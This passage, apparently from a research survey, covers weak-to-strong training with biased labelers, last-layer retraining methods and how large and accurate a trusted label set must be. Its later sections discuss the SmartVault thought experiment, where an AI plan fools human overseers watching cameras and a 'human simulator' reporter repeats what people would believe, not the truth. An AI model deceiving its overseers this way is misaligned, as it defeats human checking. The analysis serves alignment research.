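Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no group labels in the training data. After fitting the student's head to the weak labels, they rank the pool by the student's confidence and keep only the most confident fraction. They then retrain the student on those examples, still using the weak labels, with a loss called generalized cross-entropy:

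loss = (1 − Pʳ)/r

where P is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, and r is a setting between 0 and 1. As r approaches 0, this becomes the usual loss, −log P, which grows without limit as P approaches 0. For P = 0.01, the usual loss is 4.6, but with r = 0.7 the generalized loss is only about 1.4. A weak label that the student strongly disagrees with therefore has less influence on training.

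The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 cases, where a case is one pair of networks on one dataset with one kind of imbalance. All three failures involved a biased labeler and a balanced pool. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by an average of 21.14% in relative terms, but that average combines two quite different settings.

| Dataset | Relative rise in worst-group accuracy: balanced labeler, unbalanced pool | Relative rise in worst-group accuracy: biased labeler, balanced pool |
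|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10.12% | 32.15% |
| BFFHQ | 4.06% | 3.57% |
| BG-COCO | 11.76% | 3.71% |

A relative rise of 32% would take a student from 50% to 66%, for example. That is a large improvement, but the student may still be much less accurate than a head trained on correct labels. For one Waterbirds pair with a biased labeler, Liu and colleagues plot worst-group accuracies from roughly 40% to 80%. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% with an older network and about 500 trusted images, although the two studies used different test sets.

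On Waterbirds, the remedy also did better than the loss that Burns and colleagues designed to reward confident predictions. With a biased labeler, the remedy's relative gain in worst-group accuracy was 3.4 percentage points larger.

### Why dropping conflict examples can help

With a biased labeler and a balanced pool, the student's most confident examples came almost entirely from the majority groups, and nearly all of them had correct weak labels. Keeping only these discarded most of the conflict examples, which is the opposite of what deep feature reweighting does. Yet selection helped more than the new loss in this setting. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the loss.

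A student can improve even when none of its conflict examples is labeled correctly, as a small case shows. Suppose that three entries of the student's representation encode the kind of bird and one encodes the background, each as +1 or −1, and that the labeler always follows the background. On a balanced pool, the only head that fits the labeler's labels has a weight of 1 on the background entry and 0 on the bird entries, so the student gets every conflict example wrong.

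If we drop the conflict examples, all four entries match the label on every remaining example, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Least-squares training that starts from zero finds the smallest such weights, which are 1/4 each. On a conflict example, the three bird entries add 3/4 toward the correct label and the background entry adds 1/4 toward the wrong one, so the student is right every time.

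Dropping the conflict examples removes labels that penalize using the core feature, and the feature the student then relies on depends on its representation. If three of its entries had shown the background and only one the bird, the same procedure would have left every conflict example wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues had this problem with their Waterbirds network, even with correct labels, when they trained it without the minority groups.

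We also used the right answers to choose which images to drop in this example. The student's confidence could not have identified them, because its first head gives conflict examples and ordinary ones equally strong scores. The remedy needs a labeler that is biased enough to cause harm but not so consistent that its student becomes equally confident on every example.

The remedy also requires choosing the fraction to keep and the value of r. Liu and colleagues tried several values of each, and their setup allows for reserving 20% of the balanced, correctly labeled test images for validation. On Waterbirds, that would be about 360 images. If they used these images to choose the settings, the remedy still depended on a trusted set almost as large as the one deep feature reweighting uses to fit a head. They did not compare using such images to choose settings with using them to fit a head.

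### Later work on biased weak labels

Selecting confident examples is one way to decide which weak labels to use. *Trust Functions* (2026) focuses on this decision and tries to learn when to trust the labeler. It also cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilize the student's training when the data changes. A shortcut can produce such labels, because a labeler that relies on the background may label a landbird over water as a waterbird with high confidence.

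Using several labelers can help if their errors differ. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) consider labelers whose training data differs from the student's, and learn how much weight to give each one as the student trains. This could reduce the influence of a labeler that has learned an unusual shortcut, but no choice of weights removes a shortcut that all the labelers share.

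Older work also found that balanced data can sometimes help without new labels. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) studies a classifier that has learned a shortcut from its original data. The classifier then trains on its own predictions for new data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. This reduced its reliance on the shortcut in experiments with colored digits and celebrity photographs, but self-training made the classifier worse when it started with only 72% accuracy.

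The two-feature example has a similar threshold. Suppose a head labels a balanced pool, we refit it to those labels by least squares, and we repeat the process. The weight on the shortcut shrinks toward zero only if the head starts out right on slightly more than half of the conflict examples. Below that threshold, each round makes the head rely more on the shortcut. A developer would need some correctly labeled conflict examples to find out which side of the threshold the head is on.

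Choosing between labelers raises the same difficulty, because students copy systematic errors more readily than random ones. The most accurate labeler is therefore not always the best. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) evaluates labelers by the errors a particular student would inherit. It examines when unlabeled data is enough to determine how best to combine the labelers, and how many correct labels a developer needs when it is not.

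## How large, balanced and accurate must the trusted set be?

The trusted set in deep feature reweighting provides four things, each with its own cost:

- **Correct class labels**, such as waterbird or landbird.
- **Group labels**, which also record the value of the shortcut, such as land or water.
- **Conflict examples**, which someone has to find before anyone can label them.
- **Data for choosing settings**, such as the strength of the penalty on the head's weights.

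Later methods do without some of these but still depend on the others, so a low label count can be misleading.

### Sizes on the benchmarks

The smallest group determines the size of a balanced set. The table uses the held-out group sizes that Hill and colleagues list.

| Dataset | Held-out examples | Smallest group | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,199 | 133 | 532 |
| CelebA | 19,867 | 182 | 728 |
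| MultiNLI | 82,462 | 613 | 3,678 |
| CivilComments | 45,180 | 2,111 | 8,444 |

In the CivilComments row, any mention of an identity counts as one shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues used 16 overlapping groups for that dataset, so their set was a different size.

Building a balanced set can require labeling many more images than the set contains. Blond men make up 0.9% of the held-out CelebA images, so someone labeling images at random would go through nearly 20,000 to find 182. This extra labeling is easy to overlook in Waterbirds because its held-out images already have balanced backgrounds. If they had the same frequencies as its training set, finding 133 waterbirds on land would require labeling about 11,400 images.

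The search requires less labeling when a program can detect the shortcut. A word search could find the 6,044 held-out MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation. People would then need to label only those pairs, instead of all 82,462, to find the 613 in which one sentence follows from the other.

Choosing settings also requires conflict examples. Kirichenko and colleagues use half of the held-out Waterbirds data for this, which includes about 66 waterbirds on land. If a head gets 90% of these images right, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

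### What happens as the set shrinks?

There is little direct evidence on how large the trusted set must be. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the number of retraining images only on ImageNet-9, the nine-class dataset they used to study backgrounds. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) kept the size constant and varied the share of examples from the worst group.

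They started with a balanced set and replaced some worst-group examples with others from the same class. On CelebA, the balanced set had 92 images from each group. With a quarter of the worst-group examples left, it had 23 blond men and 161 blond women. Keeping a quarter of the worst-group examples produced an average of 67% of the total gain in worst-group accuracy over ERM across the four benchmarks. On Waterbirds, the results became inconsistent when fewer than ten worst-group examples remained.

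The two-feature example from deep feature reweighting suggests why a few conflict examples can help so much. In a balanced set of m examples, chance gives the shortcut a weight of roughly 0.7/√m, compared with 0.5 for the core feature. With 100 examples, the shortcut's weight is about 0.07. If that weight happens to favor the shortcut, accuracy on conflict examples falls from 84% to about 80%.

Overfitting to other features can do more damage. Adding k irrelevant features, each with variance 1, adds noise with a variance of about 0.5k/(m − k) to the least-squares head's score. The table shows the resulting accuracy for k = 100, ignoring the small weight the head puts on the shortcut by chance.

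| Balanced examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 200 | 72% |
| 500 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 82% |
| Unlimited | 84% |

The size needed therefore depends heavily on how many features the head can use. This formula applies only when examples outnumber features, which they don't in Waterbirds.

### Balancing only the classes

Part of the gain comes from balancing the classes, which requires no knowledge of the shortcut. LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on held-out data, sampling each class equally often but ignoring the groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

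| Data for the new head | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Balanced by class | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Balanced by group | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes works well on CivilComments but leaves a 13-point gap on CelebA. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so balancing raises the share of blond men in the retraining data from 0.9% to only about 3%. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, so the method has almost no effect there. It requires a class label for every held-out example but no group labels, even for choosing settings.

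### Choosing examples by disagreement

To reduce the number of class labels, LaBonte and colleagues propose selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). Its most successful version starts with a network trained by ERM, a copy saved earlier in the same training run, and held-out inputs without labels:

1. Run every held-out input through both networks.
2. Measure how far apart their predicted probabilities are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
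3. Select the n inputs with the largest divergence and ask for their class labels.
4. Continue training the existing head on those examples, drawing equally from each class.

The two networks tend to disagree more on conflict examples, because a network usually learns simple patterns early and changes its predictions on harder examples later. Disagreement can reveal conflict examples whichever network relies more on the shortcut. This helps on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls during training. Selecting examples by disagreement gave 79.1% worst-group accuracy there, compared with 65.8% for selecting examples that the early network misclassified.

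SELF scored 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on MultiNLI. The selected set can be as small as 20 examples, not counting the labels used to choose settings. LaBonte and colleagues choose settings by comparing worst-group accuracies on the other half of the held-out data, which requires both group and class labels. They report that SELF still works with 1% of those group labels. On CelebA, that would be about 100 images, which would include only about one blond man if drawn at random.

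It is also unclear how much the selection contributes. Continuing to train on randomly selected examples gave 91.1% on Waterbirds, 80.2% on CelebA, 80.5% on CivilComments and 65.0% on MultiNLI. Selecting by disagreement was clearly better only on MultiNLI, and even there random selection's results varied considerably between runs.

### Giving more weight to poorly predicted examples

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), the method introduced in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, keeps all the held-out examples but gives more weight to those the first network predicts poorly. It needs the trained network and held-out examples with class labels. The weight of example i is proportional to

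exp(−γpᵢ) / nᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the example's label, nᵢ is the number of held-out examples in that class, and γ is a setting of at least 0. At γ = 0, the method only balances the classes.

Suppose 5% of a class are conflict examples, and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on ordinary examples and 0.15 on conflict examples. With γ = 4, each conflict example gets e^(4 × 0.8) ≈ 24.5 times the weight of an ordinary one, so conflict examples make up 56% of the class's weight. This roughly balances the class without anyone identifying the background, but the developer still needs group labels to choose γ.

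### Sampling both ends of the loss

In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) try to avoid using group labels even when choosing settings. Their method, EVaLS, splits held-out examples with class labels into two parts. From each class in one part, it takes the k examples with the highest loss under the first network and the k with the lowest, then retrains the last layer on them. High-loss examples tend to come from the minority group and low-loss examples from the majority.

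They prove that some choice of the two ends can balance the groups under certain conditions, assuming that each group's scores follow a normal distribution. If the minority's scores vary more than the majority's, such a choice always exists. If they vary less, one requirement is

ε ≥ sigmoid(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₁² − σ₂²)) − log(σ₁/σ₂))

where ε is the minority's share of the class, the sigmoid of x is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with subscript 1 for the majority and 2 for the minority. If the variances are 2 and 1 and the means differ by 3, the minority's share must be at least 0.8%. If the means differ by only 2, it must be at least 8.7%, so the requirement would fail for a minority of 5%. The theorem does not provide the cutoffs, so EVaLS has to choose k by experiment.

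EVaLS uses the other part of the held-out data to choose its settings. An existing algorithm uses the first network's predictions to divide these examples into two environments where the shortcut and label are related differently. EVaLS splits the environments by class and selects the settings with the best accuracy in the worst environment. On datasets with spurious correlations, the minority group's share of a class differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between environments. On CivilComments and MultiNLI, the differences were only about one or two points, so Ghaznavi and colleagues used EVaLS-GL, a version that uses group labels to choose settings.

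Their comparison of worst-group accuracies includes UrbanCars, an image dataset with two shortcuts.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| SELF | 91.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% | 66.0% | 70.7% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 68.7% | 73.4% |
| EVaLS-GL | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% | 68.0% | 75.1% |
| EVaLS | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% | – | – |
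| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 79.6% | 70.1% | 74.7% |

LaBonte and colleagues report 79.1% for SELF on CivilComments, much higher than its score here, probably because they merged all identities into one shortcut. The methods also need different labels after the first stage of training.

| Method | Class labels for the new head | Group labels for the new head | Group labels for choosing settings |
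|---|---|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting | Balanced set | Yes | Yes |
| SELF | Selected examples | No | Yes |
| AFR | All held-out examples | No | Yes |
| EVaLS-GL | All held-out examples | No | Yes |
| EVaLS | All held-out examples | No | No |

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group-labeled data should use it to fit the model as well as to choose settings. Deep feature reweighting's higher scores on Waterbirds and CelebA support this. EVaLS is most useful when no such data exists, though Ghaznavi and colleagues warn that it may perform poorly on small datasets because it selects so few examples.

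Group labels can also leave out a shortcut. UrbanCars has one that its group labels do not record, and all four methods that fit the head without group labels did better there than deep feature reweighting. Ghaznavi and colleagues tested this with images that had two shortcuts, style and color. When color agreed with the label 95% of the time, they report that deep feature reweighting dropped by 34.55% if balanced only by style rather than by both. A trusted set has to be balanced for every shortcut the student might use, including those nobody has noticed.

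### Why did unbalanced data seem to help?

LaBonte and colleagues also trained a network on a random 95% of the data and retrained its last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. On three of the four benchmarks, this gave higher worst-group accuracy than training the network on all the data, by up to 17%. They called this gain a "free lunch". Both parts of the data had the same group imbalance, so the gain did not seem to come from better group balance.

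Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all the training examples in a class shrink toward the class average. Large groups dominate these averages, which could bias the original head. The features of held-out examples do not collapse this way, so a head retrained on them might approach the maximum-margin boundary and rely less on the shortcut.

They tested this by measuring

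collapse = (1/K) · tr(W B†)

where K is the number of classes, W is the covariance of features around their class averages, B is the covariance of the class averages around their overall mean, tr is the trace and † marks a pseudo-inverse. The value approaches zero as the features collapse. Calculating it exactly for ResNet-50 would take about 150 GiB of memory, so they estimated the trace from random vectors, which took 2.3 MiB.

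The measure fell during the first few epochs (passes through the data), then leveled off without approaching zero, even after more than three times the usual training. The distance between a group's closest examples and the boundary also predicted the group's test accuracy poorly, with a correlation of about 0.28 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments. Hill and colleagues therefore rejected the hypothesis.

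They attribute this to better group balance, and their experiments with controlled group sizes support that explanation. The free-lunch comparison had used networks trained by sampling examples from small classes more often. This sampling can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments, and retraining the head recovered the lost accuracy.

The main class-balanced result for Waterbirds used held-out images with balanced backgrounds. That balance does not explain the gain LaBonte and colleagues found when they split data with the same imbalance.

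Hill and colleagues also attribute the success of AFR and SELF to implicit balancing. They conclude that last-layer methods that do not use group labels probably cannot outperform deep feature reweighting. The UrbanCars results suggest that this holds only if the group labels cover every important shortcut.

### Wrong labels in the trusted set

These experiments do not show how many wrong class labels a trusted set can contain. Ye and colleagues have come closest to testing this by flipping Waterbirds labels, but the flips also affected the earlier layers. The two-feature example can isolate the effect of wrong labels on the head.

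Suppose we flip each label in a balanced set at random with probability e. The average product of the core feature and the label falls from 1 to 1 − 2e, and the shortcut's average product with the label stays at zero. The least-squares weights are then (1 − 2e)/2 and 0. As long as e is below 1/2, every score keeps its sign, so with unlimited examples the errors don't change any predictions.

If the label errors occur only on conflict examples, they all favor the shortcut. Half of a balanced set consists of conflict examples, so if 10% of all labels are wrong, 20% of the conflict labels are wrong. A labeler that copies the shortcut with probability 0.2 and otherwise gives the correct label would have the same error rates.

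| Share of all trusted labels that are wrong | Conflict accuracy, random errors | Conflict accuracy, errors only on conflict examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 84% |
| 5% | 84% | 78% |
| 10% | 84% | 69% |
| 25% | 84% | 16% |

These figures assume unlimited examples, so more data would not reduce the damage from systematic errors, though it would reduce the damage from random ones. With 500 examples and 100 irrelevant features, random errors in 10% of the labels lower accuracy from 79% to about 76%. In this example, even 200 correct labels give 72% accuracy, which is better than an unlimited supply in which 10% of the labels are wrong and all the errors are on conflict examples.

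Errors in group labels can matter even when the class labels are correct. Hill and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on this kind of noise by Stromberg and colleagues, who call it "domain label noise" in their title.

Suppose 5% of the waterbirds in the training set have the wrong background label. Of the 56 on land, about 53 are still labeled correctly, but about 53 of the 1,057 on water are also labeled "land", so only half of the apparent conflict examples are real. The same happens with landbirds. A set balanced using these labels contains about 25% conflict examples instead of 50%, and in the two-feature example, accuracy on conflict examples falls from 84% to 63%.

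### Selecting examples when the labeler follows the shortcut

The methods that reduce annotation rely on correct class labels, and they can fail if the weak labeler provides those labels. If the labeler always follows the background, for example, it never labels a bird on land as a waterbird, so the group "waterbird on land" appears empty. Deep feature reweighting would then have no examples to draw from that group, even if every background label were correct.

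How AFR fails depends on what the student has learned. If the student also follows the background, it gives the wrong label a high probability on conflict examples, so AFR gives them little weight. If the student follows the bird instead, it gives the wrong label a low probability, so AFR treats the conflict examples as poorly predicted. With the same numbers as before, their share of the weight rises from 5% to 56%. Because all of their labels are now wrong, AFR would train the new head to use the shortcut that the student had avoided.

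EVaLS ranks examples by the same kind of loss, so it has the same problem. Its method of choosing settings also fails, because a head that predicts from the background alone is 100% accurate in every environment when accuracy is measured against the weak labels.

A labeler that only sometimes follows the shortcut leaves some useful examples. Suppose 5% of a pool consists of conflict examples, and the labeler gets a fifth of them right but also mislabels 2% of the ordinary examples. A student that follows the background will have high loss on the correctly labeled conflict examples (1% of the pool) and the mislabeled ordinary ones (1.9%). About two-thirds of the examples that AFR upweights would therefore have wrong labels.

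SELF is more promising because it selects inputs without using their labels. If the weak labeler labels the selected conflict examples, it will get them wrong and the new head will learn the shortcut, but a developer could instead ask a trusted expert to label only those inputs. However, LaBonte and colleagues tested disagreement in networks trained on correct labels. A student trained on the background-reading labeler's labels might learn the background early and keep using it, in which case its earlier and later versions would agree on the conflict examples.

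A developer can also check the trusted set by sending a random sample of its conflict examples to a second expert. If the expert finds no wrong labels in a sample of 60, the developer can be about 95% confident that the error rate on conflict examples is below 5%. This works only if the second expert doesn't share the first one's shortcut.

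## Could a trusted set exist where humans cannot check the answers?

A second expert can catch wrong labels in a trusted set only by judging the conflict examples better than the weak labeler did. On Waterbirds this is easy, because anyone who knows birds can correct a labeler who looks at the background. On a task beyond every human's ability, there may be no better judge. The objection to last-layer retraining on such tasks runs as follows:

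1. The trusted set must contain conflict examples, on which the human shortcut gives the wrong answer.
2. Labeling those examples correctly takes a judge who does not follow the shortcut.
3. On tasks beyond human ability, no available judge is better than the humans who follow it.
4. So nobody can label the conflict examples correctly, or even tell which inputs they are.

On a yes-or-no question, recognizing a conflict example is as hard as labeling it, because anyone who knows that the shortcut's answer is wrong also knows that the other answer is right.

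The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is open to doubt. A better judge may be available, since a team with a month and good software can judge better than a reviewer with five minutes. A proof-checking program or later events could also show whether an answer is right. Correct labels don't always require a judge, because someone can build an input around a known answer, as Sagawa and colleagues did when they pasted birds onto backgrounds. The trusted set does need conflict examples, but they might come from easier inputs, where the shortcut also fails but people can still check the answer. That helps only if a head trained on easy examples also works on hard ones.

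The argument against a trusted set is strongest for the most general human shortcut, which is to accept whatever looks right after careful inspection. This shortcut has no visible marker like a watery background, and the examples where it gives the wrong answer are exactly the ones that fool people.

Trusted labels therefore have to be correct where the weak labeler's shortcut fails, and the labeled examples have to resemble the hard inputs that the model will later judge. Four kinds of source each meet both conditions in some domains.

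### Answers checked by machine

Suppose reviewers judge mathematical proofs by how polished they read. Polish is then the shortcut, and validity is the core feature. If the proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, a program can check every step. It can therefore correctly label the conflict examples, which are polished proofs with gaps and clumsy but valid proofs.

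Lean can even provide labels for questions that no human has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures that Bloom selected from 652 open problems on a website of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, an AI system had to prove or disprove it in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). Nobody knew the answers to those two problems in advance, so for tasks of this kind there is a better judge than any human.

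But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. Someone still has to check that this statement means the same as the original conjecture. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, the research institute Epoch AI explains that 50 of the benchmark's 68 statements came from an existing Google collection and that it directed an AI system to write the other 18, which it warns may contain errors. A human shortcut could return at this stage, although a short statement is easier to inspect than a long proof.

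A failed check is also weaker evidence than a successful one. An informal proof may be valid even if nobody has managed to write it out in Lean, so a developer who labeled every such proof "invalid" would introduce a new kind of error.

The larger limit is that most of the questions at issue, such as whether a program follows its user's intentions, have no formal statement. Software developers usually use tests instead, but tests often fail to capture what people meant, as a recent audit of the benchmark SWE-bench Pro shows. The benchmark's programming tasks come from the histories of real software projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the tests for a new feature without breaking existing ones. The audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken.

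An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. Neither group examined the other 445 tasks, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the cases unsolvable.

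Some of the tests were too strict and rejected working code because it differed from the original programmer's solution. Others covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete code could pass. For a trusted set, low-coverage tests are the greater danger, because broken code that passes them is a conflict example with the wrong label. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%.

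People had also trusted SWE-bench Pro for some time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended it when the company stopped using its predecessor, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026. The later audit retracted that recommendation.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Events can settle questions that nobody could judge beforehand. Suppose a model predicts which of several new battery designs will still hold a charge after two years, while engineers judge the designs by their resemblance to familiar ones. After two years of testing, the engineers can see which batteries work without following the model's reasoning. The conflict examples are the familiar-looking designs that failed and the odd-looking ones that worked.

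The way people choose what to test can remove these examples. If engineers build only the designs they like, the group of odd-looking designs that work will be empty, just as "waterbird on land" is empty when the labeler follows the background. To fill it, they would have to build some designs chosen at random, which costs money and would be reckless when testing whether a plan is catastrophic. Past outcomes are cheaper, but they may be in a pretrained model's training data. A head could then do well by using features that reflect memorized results, which would not help with new designs.

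We also observe outcomes through instruments, which can mislead us in the same way as the original evidence. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates complicated machinery to protect a diamond. People judge the system's plans by what the cameras will show. A plan could let a thief take the diamond while the cameras still show it in place, and checking the cameras again later would then confirm the wrong answer.

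Later evidence sometimes helps. In one version of the story, the thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. But a more competent thief would leave no clue. Outcomes can therefore correct a shortcut in how people predict what they will observe, but they can't correct a false belief that every later observation supports.

The people who judge the outcome may also have changed. Christiano and colleagues point out that a day later we can tell whether we have eaten or been shot, but not necessarily whether we have been manipulated into a view we would have rejected. In a trusted set labeled by people's later satisfaction, successful manipulation would count as a good outcome.

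### Slow or AI-assisted experts

More time and expertise can remove a shortcut that comes from haste or ignorance. First Proof is an example of careful judgment in mathematics. According to Nature, the project gave ten research-level problems to four AI systems and had anonymous specialists assess the answers. Two or three referees reviewed each question and gave one of four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. For the middle grades, they recorded whether the fault was in the mathematics or the citations.

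These examples closely resemble hard cases, but the set is small. If each system gave one answer per problem, the project would produce 40 graded answers, whereas deep feature reweighting used about 500 images for a task with two kinds of bird.

Careful experts also make many mistakes at the edge of their ability. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, and a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. On June 12, it released a corrected version, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The table shows the share for each part of the benchmark, calculated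 from the published counts.

| Part of the benchmark | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Some of the errors may have been in the problems' wording rather than their answers, so the share of wrong answers may have been lower than 42%. Errors were also no more common in the hardest tier. Still, a trusted set built from experts' first-draft answers at this level could easily have an error rate in the tens of percent.

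The correction is encouraging in one respect, because a slower, AI-assisted process found mistakes that the original experts had missed. Reviewers working this way are better judges than the experts were on their own, which is what a trusted set requires. But the error count includes only mistakes that the AI systems or the reviewers could recognize. Mistakes that look right to both remain in the corrected set, and these are the conflict examples for the general shortcut of accepting what looks right.

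Christiano and colleagues consider a much stronger form of assistance, in which AI systems speed up science until people understand the world as well as possible, and people then label examples using that understanding. They assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest. Their counterexample is that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than any process people can follow. For instance, a model that predicts how a protein folds could take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain the folding. The SmartVault's AI system might therefore exploit facts the assisted experts have not yet discovered.

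This objection depends on how much a developer will spend. Christiano and colleagues want a method that costs only slightly more than training the unaligned model, because they expect developers to avoid an expensive one. A developer willing to spend far more per example on a small trusted set than on ordinary training data could reduce the gap, but might not close it.

If the assistant learned from the same weak labels as the student, it may share the shortcut, and its agreement with the experts would add little evidence that their answers are correct.

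### Inputs built with a known answer

The person who writes a question can know its answer even when it is hard for others to find. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors of the product, which may be impractical for anyone else to compute. People building a trusted set can also plant a shortcut on purpose. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, did this with school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They picked one of the two solutions at random and added a distracting feature to it, such as a statement that some character agreed with it, so the feature did not predict which solution was correct.

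Adding that statement of agreement lowered the accuracy of most of the tested methods for getting true answers from a language model by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. A builder therefore has to add shortcuts that affect the model's answers, because balancing the set for punctuation would not correct a preference for answers that people agree with.

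This source covers only shortcuts that the builder knows about. Canavan and colleagues worry most about features that humans cannot detect and that are more prominent to the model than truth. Nobody can deliberately plant such a feature.

Planted flaws also provide only one of the two labels. A programmer who hides a security hole in a piece of code can confidently label it "unsafe". To label another piece "safe" with the same confidence, someone has to know that it contains no holes, including kinds nobody has thought of. If some of the "safe" code contains such holes, the labels are wrong on exactly the examples where the human shortcut fails.

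Christiano and colleagues propose a version of this method for the SmartVault. A trusted person operates the machinery, tries to fool other people who watch the video, and then labels the result. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits one of them, while the observers check three others and see nothing wrong. The operator then labels correctly a case that the observers misjudged, which adds a real conflict example to the trusted set.

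These examples teach a model not to copy the observers' oversights. But a model that checked all hundred weaknesses would also fit every label, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. The set can correct people's inattention but can't go beyond their knowledge, because the operator can build only what they can conceive of.

### A head that predicts what people would say

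The SmartVault example also makes the objection more precise. Christiano and colleagues start with a network that predicts what the cameras will show. They add a second head, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter is meant to reveal what the network has already inferred about events off camera, which they call its latent knowledge. They train the reporter only on situations simple enough that people can answer the questions with confidence.

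Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator reads the answer from the network's own description of events. If the network tracks what is at each position in space, for example, the translator looks up where the diamond is.
- The human simulator takes the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from it, and gives that as the answer.

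The two reporters agree whenever people are right, so a training set of correct human labels cannot distinguish them. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the outcome of training on such labels to a coin flip. The reporters disagree when a plan fools the people watching, and only the direct translator then reports the theft. If the training set contains some human mistakes, the human simulator fits it better because it reproduces those mistakes.

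A last layer retrained without conflict examples gives whichever answer takes up more of the representation, as in the earlier case with three bird entries and one background entry.

Correctly labeled conflict examples change this. If the representation has one entry that always equals the true answer and another that always equals the human answer, the weight on each entry is the share of conflict examples labeled with that answer, as with the labeler that sometimes copies the shortcut. The head therefore predicts whichever answer is the more common label among those examples.

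Suppose slow experts label 1,000 examples. They label 10 conflict examples correctly but miss the shortcut on 15 others and label those incorrectly. The set is 98.5% accurate, but the weights are 0.4 on the truth and 0.6 on the human answer, so the head is wrong on every conflict example. If the experts had discarded the 15 examples as too uncertain, the weights would be 1 and 0, and the head would always be right. A few correctly labeled conflict examples can therefore be enough in this noise-free case, but only if they outnumber the mislabeled ones.

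The same calculation applies to the errors in FrontierMath. If 42% of a trusted set's labels were wrong and every error agreed with the human shortcut, correctly labeled conflict examples would also have to make up more than 42% of the set. Errors unrelated to the shortcut would do much less harm. The published error counts do not separate the two kinds.

### Replies to the human-simulator problem

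Christiano and colleagues allow the reporter to be any network, so it could process the predicted video and work through the evidence as a human would. A retrained last layer cannot do this, because it can only add up features that the frozen network has already computed. It becomes a human simulator only if those features represent what people would conclude, in a form that a linear classifier can read. This restriction is an advantage of the method, but it also means that the last layer can report the truth only if the truth is linearly decodable too.

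Christiano and colleagues also look for ways to favor the direct translator when the labels do not, such as penalizing complicated reporters. The translator only has to specify how the network represents a few human concepts, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. Their counterexample is a very large network that describes the world in terms of atoms or fields. Translating that description into "the diamond is in the room" could take more rules than imitating a person.

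Another proposal is to prefer reporters that rely on earlier steps of the network's computation. The network infers that a thief has taken the diamond before it predicts what the camera will show, so such a reporter should be more likely to base its answer on the theft itself. Christiano and colleagues compare this to attaching a head at every layer and preferring the earlier heads. If the true answer is easier to read partway through a network, the last layer is a poor place to look for it, and the heads that Hameed and colleagues fitted to all layers would be a better starting point.

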